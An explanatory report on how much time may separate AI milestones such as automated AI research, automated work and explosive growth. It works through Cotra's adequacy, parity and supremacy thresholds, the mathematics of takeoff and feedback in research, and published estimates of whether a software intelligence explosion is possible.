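# How much time is likely to separate the major milestones of AI-driven change

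## The milestones and the dispute over the time between them

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the world tend to give a single year, but forecasters have different events in mind. Some mean the point at which AI systems take over AI research. Others mean the automation of most paid work, economic growth several times faster than today's, or industry so large that it must expand into space. In this report, a milestone is an event of this kind that is defined precisely enough to be dated, and an interval is the time between two milestones.

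Much of the disagreement is about the time between milestones. For example, even if a leading AI company stopped needing people to do its research in 2029, people could still disagree about whether the economy would be transformed by 2031 or by 2059.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, lean toward the early date. They argue that automating AI research and development (R&D) could compress years of AI progress into months, and that the resulting systems could bring new medicines and technologies forward by years or decades. But they grant that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory review would still take time.

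Economists lean much more toward the late date. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups to suppose that by 2030 AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days. On that assumption, the economists forecast US growth of 3.5% a year by 2050. At that rate the economy doubles in about twenty years, which is fast but slower than during the postwar boom. The AI experts in the same survey forecast only 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. By contrast, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there is a pretty good chance the world of 2050 will differ from ours as much as ours differs from the world of hunter-gatherers.

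These people all assume that powerful AI arrives, and they still disagree about what follows. Karger and colleagues traced most of the variance in the experts' long-run forecasts to beliefs about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less of it to beliefs about the pace of AI progress. One reason for caution is that most of the economists doubt the premise they were asked to reason from. They gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, and people don't always think hard about scenarios they consider unlikely.

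### The milestones in rough order

Seven milestones come up again and again:

1. AI research continues at nearly full speed without humans.
2. An AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
3. Remote work becomes automatable: AI could do nearly any job that a person can do through a computer.
4. AI and robots are in fact doing most work.
5. The economy grows several times faster than it does today.
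6. AI becomes self-sufficient, so that a population of AI systems and machines could maintain itself and grow without humans.
7. Energy use reaches a thousand times today's.

The milestones are only roughly in order, and some adjacent ones are barely distinct. Forecasters call an AI that matches the best experts "top-expert-dominating AI". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organization RAND, describes such an AI as able to automate almost all remote cognitive work, given adequate resources. This milestone therefore differs from automatable remote work only in that the computing power may not yet be available at a tolerable price.

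Other adjacent milestones could also come in either order. Self-sufficient AI requires automating only the industrial chain that makes and powers AI. That could happen while hospitals, schools and building sites still run much as they do now and growth statistics look ordinary. It could also happen well after growth has taken off, if people remain useful in a few parts of the chip industry that are hard to automate.

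The energy milestone, which Cotra and two other forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, debated in 2023, is far beyond the others. It requires a thousandfold increase in energy use, or about ten doublings. That would take more than two centuries at 3% growth a year, but a decade if energy use doubled every year. Two forecasters could therefore agree on when AI research will be automated and still differ by two hundred years on when energy use will reach this level.

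### Cotra's ladder

The most careful attempt to separate the early milestones is Cotra's, published in 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She had earlier defined AI R&D as fully automated if firing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. She concedes that the 25% threshold is arbitrary, but the choice matters because changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

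Cotra defines a series of thresholds by asking what would happen to output in a sector of the economy if all the humans were removed. In every major sector, output would still fall by 100%. Farming has more machinery than it did in the year 1000, but if nobody could do any farm work, the tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle and everyone would starve, as people would have then. Cotra's first threshold, adequacy, is reached when machines alone can make some progress, even if with great difficulty.

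Adequacy doesn't depend on how much the machines already contribute. Cotra guesses that yields would fall by well over 90% if farmers gave up their machines and worked like medieval peasants. Without the humans, yields would fall by 100%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

Her next threshold is parity, which a sector reaches when losing the AIs would hurt it more than losing the humans. People may still be better at many important subtasks at that point. For example, an AI company that would lose 60% of its progress without its staff and 70% without its AIs would be at parity, even though firing the staff would be a disaster.

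The last threshold is supremacy, where removing the humans would raise output. Chess has already reached it, since computers playing alone would win far more games per dollar than teams of humans and computers. A human with a computer can hold a draw against another computer by deferring to the machine on every move, but then the human contributes nothing.

The definitions are easier to compare in symbols. Let *B* be a sector's output with both humans and AIs, *H* its output with humans alone, and *M* its output with AIs alone:

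| Threshold | Condition |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | *M* > 0 |
| Parity | *M* > *H* |
| Cotra's earlier "full automation" | *M* > 0.75 × *B* |
| Supremacy | *M* > *B* |

Cotra places her earlier definition somewhat beyond parity. The AI Futures Project uses a milestone similar to parity but limited to programming. This "Automated Coder" arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland shared this definition but still differed by two years, with medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 respectively.

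The three thresholds could be applied to any sector, but Cotra thinks two sectors, AI research and AI production, will set the pace for all the others. She uses "AI production" to mean everything that goes into building and running AI systems, including chips, the factories (fabs) that make them, the firms that equip the fabs, and power plants. Applying the three thresholds to both sectors gives six milestones.

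In 2026 she expected AI research adequacy within a couple of years, and parity in AI research perhaps a couple of years after that. Parity would in effect give the field millions of researchers instead of thousands, and she expected the resulting acceleration to bring research supremacy within one more year. Her forecast therefore puts roughly three years between adequacy and supremacy in AI research.

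Cotra expects the systems that come out of this process to need far less data than today's to learn new skills, including mining, electrical engineering, semiconductor manufacturing and the control of robots. Reaching adequacy, parity and supremacy in production would then depend mainly on deploying AI in enough places and manufacturing enough robotic hardware for it to operate. Production supremacy means that a human helper would be worse than useless for any physical goal whose completion an outsider could judge, such as launching something into space or mining some ore.

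Cotra guessed that AI had not yet reached the first milestone, adequacy, and that if giant teams of AI agents replaced every human in AI research, they would get catastrophically stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she wasn't sure, and said she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that adequacy had already arrived. Nobody is likely to check, since no company would hand over its research as soon as AI could just barely do it.

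Company figures don't settle the matter either. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic on how much of its R&D work AI does by itself, with people supervising only from a distance. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. But people were still there to choose the projects and rescue the failures. The ladder is based on what would happen if those people left, so a company could in principle reach 90% on Anthropic's measure with *M* still at zero.

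The spacing between the milestones is also one forecaster's judgment, and the later milestones are the most contested. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that AI will ever be able to do entirely without people.

### Automatable and automated

Work is automatable when AI could do it, and automated when AI does it. The list of milestones switches from automatable to automated work partway down, and many arguments about AI timelines are between people who are talking about different kinds of milestone.

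Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Later, firms build it into widely used products and workflows. Later still, it measurably affects productivity, labor markets or national security. AI researchers usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists forecast when it will have these effects. A researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may therefore both be right.

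Karger and colleagues told their survey respondents that the scenarios described capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of integration could delay adoption. They also counted a capability as achieved only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a human. The economists' 3.5% figure therefore can't reflect an assumption that AI would be too expensive or unreliable to use. They must have expected adoption to be slow for other reasons, or the gains to run into limits elsewhere in the economy.

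Other surveys are harder to interpret. In one from 2023, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. In their summary, Sarma and colleagues treat the 69-year gap as the researchers' estimate of how long adoption takes, writing that full automation requires economic deployment. Later in the same work, they list the gap among framing effects, meaning that the wording of the question changed the answer. If wording explains even half of the gap, it is poor evidence about adoption.

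Planned Obsolescence explained in January 2026 that AI could become capable of running every part of its own supply chain without yet being self-sufficient, because people might still be building and maintaining the power plants. Cotra doubts that this gap would last more than a couple of years within the AI industry, which is lightly regulated and already trying hard to automate itself, but she makes no such claim about the rest of the economy. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the outside world limits the pace of progress, since many systems have to fail in real conditions before they can improve.

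### Older definitions of takeoff

Before forecasters had lists like these, they argued about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, measured it in clock time, from the first human-level AI to a radically superintelligent one. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives the equation behind his argument:

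Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise once AI did much of the work of improving itself, and thought recalcitrance might well fall. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely.

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) measures takeoff by economic output rather than AI ability. It defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even this "slow" takeoff would be unprecedented in modern history, and it could easily fit within the "months or years" that Bostrom called moderate. Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely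 because he expected somebody to build a slightly worse version of any powerful AI first, and that version would already transform the economy.

Steady progress in AI can count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes this point by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the AI part starts at 1% of output and quadruples every year, while the rest grows at 3% a year. Starting from 100, total output in successive years is 106, 121, 172 and 367. Output more than doubles in the fourth year, and no four-year doubling comes before it, so the test classes this as a fast takeoff. Yet the AI part grew at the same rate every year, and total growth sped up only because that part became a larger share of output.

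This is why it helps to name both ends of an interval. Bostrom asked about the time between two levels of ability, and Christiano about the time between two rates of growth. Someone can expect the abilities to arrive gradually and the growth all at once without contradiction.

### Why an interval might be short

Some milestones are only a small step apart. Top-expert-dominating AI and automatable remote work are nearly the same event, so they should arrive close together even if progress is slow. The same goes for research parity and Cotra's 25% test. A forecaster who puts a year between two such milestones isn't necessarily predicting rapid progress.

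An interval can also be short because progress is fast enough to cover a large step quickly. Cotra's estimate of one year from research parity to research supremacy is a claim of this sort, as are the AI Futures Project's takeoff forecasts. With Kokotajlo's settings, the project's model puts one year between the Automated Coder and superintelligence. The interval grows to a year and nine months if one setting, how quickly AI improves at judging which research is worth doing, is changed to Lifland's value. But faster research shortens an interval only when research is what limits progress. Chan and colleagues point out that new software can be used in research almost immediately, while better hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction.

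Finally, two milestones can depend on the same missing ability. In January 2026 Cotra wrote that AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, and that this explained their weakness on long, open-ended projects. If this weakness is what keeps AI from doing independent research, it may also keep AI from doing most office jobs. Fixing it for one would then go a long way toward fixing it for the other, however far apart the two milestones look on a list.

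Bostrom described an extreme version of this idea. If a single insight long eludes programmers, he wrote, then once they find it "the AI might leapfrog from below to radically above human level". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls the single-insight assumption grossly implausible, given sixty years of slow, steady progress in AI and the many-sided nature of human intelligence. The argument from slow progress has become much weaker since then, but the one from the nature of intelligence is still good. Christiano's point about slightly worse versions also counts against a sudden leap.

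Milestones that share a bottleneck could arrive close together even without a sudden leap. The ability to learn on the job could improve gradually over several years and still hold back research, accounting and management until about the same time. It is harder to say which milestones depend on that ability. Automated research and automatable office work plausibly do, but a thousandfold rise in energy use also needs mines, factories and power plants, which would still have to be built after the ability arrived.

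## How feedback from AI research sets the time between levels of ability

If research is all that separates two milestones, the time between them depends on how far apart they are on some scale of ability and how fast AI improves at each level in between. Feedback affects this speed because better AI does more or better research, which changes how long the next improvement takes. School algebra is enough to turn an assumption about this feedback into a number of years.

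### Adding up the climb

A driver who covers ten kilometers at 100 kilometers an hour and another ten at 50 spends 6 minutes on the fast stretch and 12 on the slow one. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, times an AI's climb from one level of ability to another in the same way. Cut the climb into small gains, divide each gain by the speed of progress at that level, and add up the results:

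Interval = sum of (small gain in ability / speed of progress at that level)

The slow stretches account for most of the time between two levels of ability, as they do on a car journey. An AI that improves quickly over nine tenths of the distance and slowly over the rest will still take a long time to reach the higher level.

The formula needs a speed for every level. Economists usually make the speed proportional to ability raised to some power:

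Speed of progress = *k* × *A*^*p*

Here *A* is the measure of ability, *k* is a constant that sets the pace, and the power *p* is the strength of the feedback. Each doubling of ability requires twice as large a gain as the one before, and AI makes that gain at 2^*p* times the speed. So each doubling takes 2 / 2^*p* times as long as the last. When *p* is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. The doublings get shorter if *p* is above 1 and longer if it is below 1.

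Suppose the second milestone is ten doublings above the first milestone, about a thousandfold, and the first doubling takes 12 months. With power 1, every doubling takes 12 months, so the interval is 10 years. With power 1.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so the doublings take 12 months, 8.5 months, 6 months and so on. The tenth takes 16 days, and the interval is about 3.3 years. With power 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last. The tenth alone takes 23 years, and the interval is about 75 years.

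| Power | Each doubling takes | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times the last | 23 years | 75 years | about 2,500 years |
| 0.9 | 1.07 times the last | 22 months | 14 years | 42 years |
| 1 | the same time | 12 months | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times the last | 6 months | 7.5 years | 11 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times the last | 16 days | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

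Progress speeds up if the power is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, and people argue a great deal about which side AI research is on. But the interval changes gradually as the power crosses 1. Raising the power from 0.9 to 1.1 cuts the time for ten doublings from 14 years to 7.5, which is a big difference but far from the difference between runaway progress and progress that peters out. Forecasts of a few years or a lifetime require powers well away from 1, or milestones that are much closer together or further apart.

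In all of these cases, ability rises by the same amount over the first year. After six months, it would be up 37% with power 1.5, 41% with power 1, and 46% with power 0.5. The case with power 1.5 grows fastest in the long run but is behind at six months because more of its growth comes late in the year. Measures of AI ability aren't nearly good enough to tell these cases apart. Ord adds that even perfect measurements over a limited period couldn't establish what happens later, because the power may change as ability rises. A measured power above 1 is some evidence of an explosion, but it comes only from the period measured.

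### Where the power comes from

The usual starting point is an equation for technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

Speed of progress = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*L* is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is how productive each one is. The other two Greek letters stand for the two things that hold research back.

λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. Two people may try the same idea, and large groups lose time to coordination. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.41 times as fast.

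β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of gains that AI researchers have already used up. They removed duplicated text from training data taken from the web, and they corrected the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data used to train it. Nobody can make either discovery again, and the next improvement of the same size will probably take more work.

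With a fixed number of human researchers, ability enters the equation only through *A*^(1 − β), so the power is below 1 and progress slows. Technology nevertheless kept advancing at a steady percentage rate. Jones attributed this to technology allowing the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

AI could supply them much faster. Let *A* measure computational efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. When AI does all the research, the number of researchers is therefore *L* = *C* × *A*, where *C* is the computing power available for research. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

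Speed of progress = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

So the power *p* is 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 when λ is larger than β, that is, when the extra researchers from each doubling more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find. With λ at 0.8, for example, a β of 0.3 gives the 1.5 in the table, a β of 0.8 gives 1, and a β of 1.3 gives 0.5. Published estimates of *p* fall on both sides of 1.

Handing research to AI raises the power by λ without changing how hard ideas are to find. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.3 again, the power is 0.7 for a fixed human workforce and 1.5 for an AI workforce. If each achieved its first doubling in 12 months, ten doublings would take the human workforce about 30 years and the AI workforce 3.3 years. This is the strongest reason to expect the interval after the automation of AI research to be shorter than a projection from human-led progress would suggest.

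The derivation holds computing power constant, which is reasonable over a year or two because new chips and data centers take time to build, but less so over 75 years. It also leaves out human researchers, though versions with a mixed workforce exist. Ord points out that it describes an explosion of AI labor rather than of intelligence, since efficiency gains increase the number of AI researchers without making any of them smarter. He regards it as something of a lower bound because AI could also do research on making its successors more intelligent, and presumably would wherever that was more useful.

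### Two quantities called *r*

This literature uses the letter *r* for two different quantities. Ord uses it for the power in the growth law. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* uses it for the returns to research, meaning the number of times the measure of AI progress doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If research effort grows at a steady percentage rate, the measure grows at *r* times that rate.

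In Jones's equation, the returns to research equal λ / β. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the percentage growth of *A* is proportional to *L*^λ / *A*^β. That growth is steady only if *L*^λ and *A*^β grow at the same percentage rate, so *A* must grow λ / β times as fast as *L*.

Both quantities have their threshold at 1, because λ / β is above 1 exactly when 1 + λ − β is. Away from the threshold, they differ:

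Power = 1 + β × (returns to research − 1)

Returns of 2 could come from λ = 1 and β = 0.5, or from λ = 0.4 and β = 0.2. In the first case the power is 1.5 and ten doublings take 3.3 years, while in the second the power is 1.2 and they take 5.8 years. Mistaking returns of 2 for a power of 2 would give 2 years. An estimate of the returns is enough to tell whether progress accelerates, but calculating the interval also requires knowing how much researchers duplicate each other's work.

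### Solomonoff's infinity point

If the power in the growth law is above 1, the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. The curve of ability against time then approaches a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote or a singularity. With power 1.5 and a first doubling of 12 months, the singularity comes after 41 months.

Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) was among the first papers to work through an example of feedback from AI research. At the time, a few thousand creative scientists and engineers were halving the cost of computing about every four years. Solomonoff reasoned that adding an AI research community of the same size would cut the halving time to two years. Cheaper computing would then allow a larger AI community, which would make computing cheaper still.

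Ord gives a simplified version in which AI does all the work. Each doubling of computing speed doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so they finish the next doubling in half the time. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the next takes 1, then half a year, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … approaches 4, so computing speed would be infinite by the end of the fourth year. This is the growth law with a power of 2.

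In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec instead assumed that each step in knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. Speed then grows exponentially if people add knowledge at a steady pace. But if computers make the discoveries, at a rate proportional to their own speed, then speed again increases at a rate proportional to its square.

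Solomonoff's original equations also include a budget, which makes them more useful for dating milestones. If a society spends enough each year to buy, at initial prices, an AI community as large as the human one, it reaches the "infinity point" in under five years. Spending a tenth as much takes it about 11 years, and spending a hundredth takes over 21. A hundredfold cut in spending lengthens the interval less than fivefold because computing keeps getting cheaper and the society keeps accumulating machines, even on the smaller budget.

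He based his forecast on the middle case. He expected AI with the capacity of the whole computer science community about ten years after the first machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science. AI with many times the community's capacity would follow about 11 years later. He didn't believe in the infinity, noting that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He settled for growth of at least a hundredfold by that date, which was enough for his last milestone.

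A forecaster can generally do the same and ignore the asymptote, which may be far off even when progress accelerates. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that the asymptote gets further away as the power falls toward 1, but disappears only when the power reaches 1. With a power of 1.1 and a first doubling of 12 months, the asymptote is about 15 years away, twice as far as the tenth doubling. Moravec also found that growth can be faster than exponential and have no asymptote if speed is proportional to ability times its own logarithm, which rises faster than ability itself but more slowly than any higher power of it.

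### Improvement comes in rounds

Ord's main argument is that growth without an asymptote, which looks like a mathematical curiosity in these equations, should be the normal case because the equations treat improvement as continuous when it comes in rounds. An AI helps design a successor, which can start the next round only after the company has trained and tested it. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

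If every round takes a year, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. Each one adds a finite amount, so ability can't become infinite, however large the gains are. Growth can still be far faster than exponential. For example, if ability starts at 1 and each round adds the square of current ability, successive rounds bring it to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and more than three million. It passes the ten-doubling mark in the fourth year.

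Ord then proves that an asymptote occurs exactly when two conditions both hold. The rounds must shorten quickly enough that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, and their combined gains must exceed any fixed limit.

For example, if the rounds take 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no asymptote, however large the gains are. If the *n*th round instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, the total is finite and there is an asymptote, even if the gains shrink as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. But the asymptote would arrive roughly a century after the start, so a forecaster who learned that AI progress was "heading for a singularity" in this sense would still know very little about the next ten years.

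The interval depends more on how short a round can get. Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds could shrink toward nothing. Some loops take only seconds, as when an AI rewrites the software that organizes its own work, but they improve a small part of the system and soon run out of improvements. Better ways of training the underlying model take months to develop, and a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. AI might shorten each of these loops a good deal, but some minimum would probably remain.

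If each round in the worked example produces exactly one doubling and takes at least 3 months, then with power 1.5 the first five rounds take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months. The sixth would have taken about two months without the minimum, but it and every later round take 3. Ten doublings therefore take about 49 months instead of 40. The minimum delays distant milestones more, so twenty doublings would take 6.6 years instead of 3.4.

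The total depends on the assumption of one doubling per round. If each round after the fifth produced two doublings, the AI would need only three more rounds to pass the tenth doubling, and the total would be about 43 months. A minimum round length therefore limits the speed of progress only if there is also a limit to how much a single round can achieve.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) reaches a similar result with a continuous equation in which an improvement takes time to feed back into research. He defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections, that compares how strongly a gain in research ability raises later research productivity with how quickly further progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next, but by no more than that factor. With a reproduction number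 of 1.5, for example, a gain becomes at most 1.5 times larger each cycle. A company that wants faster amplification must shorten the cycle or strengthen the feedback, because more research effort won't achieve it.

In Burtsev's basic model, extra computing power or staff makes AI improve faster without changing the reproduction number. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that improvements are feeding on themselves, and the feedback may cross the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration. Ord illustrates the practical effect with a tenfold speed-up, which does not require a power above 1. If AI made research ten times faster and did nothing else, a decade of human-led progress would take a year, and every interval that depended only on research would shrink by 90%.

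Ord sketches how the process might go. Ability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of research gets shorter, approaching machine speed, and growth accelerates. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate. Eventually it levels off as the system approaches a limit, which might be the efficiency of silicon chips, what a neural network can do with a given amount of computing power, or a lack of training data on some subjects. Burtsev also expects strong feedback to be temporary, though a scientific advance could make room for more improvement.

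On this picture, the time between milestones depends on where they fall along the curve. Two milestones in the fast exponential stretch might be a year apart, even though the same number of doublings had earlier taken a decade. A milestone above the level where growth stops wouldn't arrive until somebody raised the limit.

### What the equations measure

The example assumes that the second milestone is ten doublings away. For a real milestone, we have to define what is doubling and estimate how many doublings are needed, and neither is easy.

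The first difficulty is that the same progress can look constant or exponential, depending on the scale used to measure it. In the Elo system for rating chess players, each player has a strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. A player's Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of that strength, so a chess program that gains the same number of Elo points every year is improving at a constant rate in rating but exponentially in strength. Ord thinks measures of AI progress in general have this problem, and Tadepalli writes that the technology level in these equations "has no natural units".

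Changing the scale doesn't change when anything happens, as long as the forecaster converts every quantity to the new scale. If a new measure is the square of the old one, ten doublings become twenty and a power of 0.5 becomes 0.75, but the interval is still 75 years. A forecaster who takes the power from the old measure and the number of doublings from the new one gets about 2,500 years instead. This is an easy mistake to make when the power comes from research on algorithmic efficiency and the number of doublings comes from benchmark scores.

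Whether there is an asymptote depends less on the scale, because if ability ever becomes infinite, its logarithm does so at the same moment. But some measures can become infinite even when the system improves only slightly. For example, the average time a system works before making a mistake becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes, but its share of correct answers only rises to 100%.

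Ord puts METR's time horizon in roughly this category. The horizon is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer tasks in the benchmark, but the system might still be poor at learning on the job or having original ideas, and another might do the same work with far less computing power.

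Computational efficiency, the quantity in the AI version of Jones's equation, is clearly connected to the amount of research AI can do, but much more loosely to most milestones. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make today's kinds of systems good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance might level off where no such check exists.

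Tadepalli has a more basic objection to counting researchers by the amount of work they do. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible, so he separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In his model, if either improves too slowly, it eventually limits overall progress. If he is right, a milestone that depends on new capabilities might not correspond to any amount of efficiency, because a company could double the number of its AI researchers ten times and still have none who could do the hardest part of the job.

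The milestones in Cotra's ladder are hard to place for a related reason. Research supremacy, the point where human researchers become a net hindrance, depends on which tasks people still do better and how much their involvement hinders the work, and nobody has a way to convert it into doublings of efficiency. On a scale from 0 for today's AI to 1 for the limit of the current approach, Burtsev puts AGI at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence at 0.8, but he says he chose these values as illustrations.

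They still have a large effect on the interval. In his reference case, speed is proportional to the square of the distance left to the limit. Without any feedback, the interval from AGI to superintelligence is then three times as long as the one from today to AGI. If superintelligence were at 0.9 instead of 0.8, it would be eight times as long.

Such a choice matters more when feedback is weak. With power 1.5 and no floor, moving the second milestone from eight doublings away to ten adds little more than a month. With power 0.5, the same move adds nearly 39 years. People who expect weak feedback therefore need a more precise definition of superintelligence than people who expect strong feedback, because under weak feedback most of the wait comes in the last few doublings.

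## Whether the feedback is strong enough to bring milestones together

Ten doublings of AI ability could take three years or seventy-five, depending on how strongly better AI speeds up AI research. People who try to estimate this effect usually ask whether a software intelligence explosion is possible, meaning self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from better software alone, with computing hardware and the number of human researchers held fixed. Companies would keep buying chips in the meantime, so this test is stricter than forecasters need. But software can improve without new factories, so if its progress can't accelerate by itself, it is harder to see how later milestones could follow automated research within months.

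### Why AI must do more tasks and do them more cheaply

Tadepalli tests for an explosion using data on recent AI progress. In his model, neither capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) nor efficiency (how much work it does with a given amount of computing power) can make up for the other.

Suppose AI can do half of the tasks in AI research. Even if efficiency gains let AI do that half with almost no resources, and all the human researchers moved to the other half, the work left to them would limit total output. On Tadepalli's baseline assumption about how far extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of another, output could never exceed about six times what the researchers would produce alone. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times.

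Capability gains eventually stop raising output because the number of chips is fixed, so an AI that learns more tasks has to spread the same computing power over more of them. If a company employs 1,000 researchers and its chips can do the work of another 9,000, output can't exceed ten times the human level, however many tasks the AI learns, unless it uses the chips more efficiently.

An explosion therefore needs returns to research above one, meaning that doubling cumulative research effort must more than double both the AI work that the chips can do and the limit set by the tasks that only people can do.

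### Estimating the returns

The efficiency returns are a ratio of two growth rates:

Efficiency returns = growth in efficiency / growth in research effort = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Both rates are on a logarithmic scale, where 0.69 means doubling every year. Tadepalli measures research effort by staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year. He puts efficiency growth at about 2.5-fold a year, a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the falling price of running openly available models that reach a given score on a graduate-level science test, after removing the effect of better hardware. The other estimates concern the computing power needed to train models, and one of them is a tenth as high as the average.

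Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a usable list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to bigger training runs, which couldn't contribute to an explosion with fixed hardware. He uses the time people took to complete 96 of METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do until then.

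| | Best estimate | 95% interval | Simulated cases above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulated cases, drawing each input from a range that covers the published evidence. The returns for capability and efficiency were both above one in 49% of cases. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy to support a probability estimate.

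Cases close to the threshold hardly differ. With returns of 1.07, doubling the total amount of research ever done (after allowing for duplicated work) eventually raises the growth rate by about 5%. With returns of 0.99, it lowers the growth rate by less than 1%, yet only the first case counts as an explosion. The difference is much larger toward the ends of the interval, where the same doubling cuts the growth rate by about a third with returns of 0.44 and more than doubles it with returns of 2.21.

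Most of this uncertainty comes from efficiency. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists other estimates of yearly progress in training efficiency that vary as widely, from 1.5-fold to tenfold. Dividing these by Tadepalli's figure for growth in research effort would give returns from about 0.5 to 2.7.

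The capability estimate is less secure than it looks because it depends on how much research consists of very long tasks, and Tadepalli estimates this from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. None took more than 18.5 hours, while real research projects can take months. Including tasks that took more than one hour lowers the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4, which is still above one but not by much.

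Tadepalli's model also leaves out factors that could change the answer in either direction. It includes computing power only as a way of running AI researchers, so computing power can't run short for training or experiments. On the other hand, the model assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, so it can't describe what happens after full automation, when many forecasters expect the fastest progress. It also treats an AI with far better research judgment than any person as only a more efficient AI.

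### What the estimates mean in years

Earlier researchers assumed full automation from the start and asked whether progress would then accelerate. In 2025 work for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated the returns to software research at between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later used computer vision data to estimate 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In Tadepalli's comparison of published figures, central estimates range from 0.83 for computer chess to Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 1.89 for language models.

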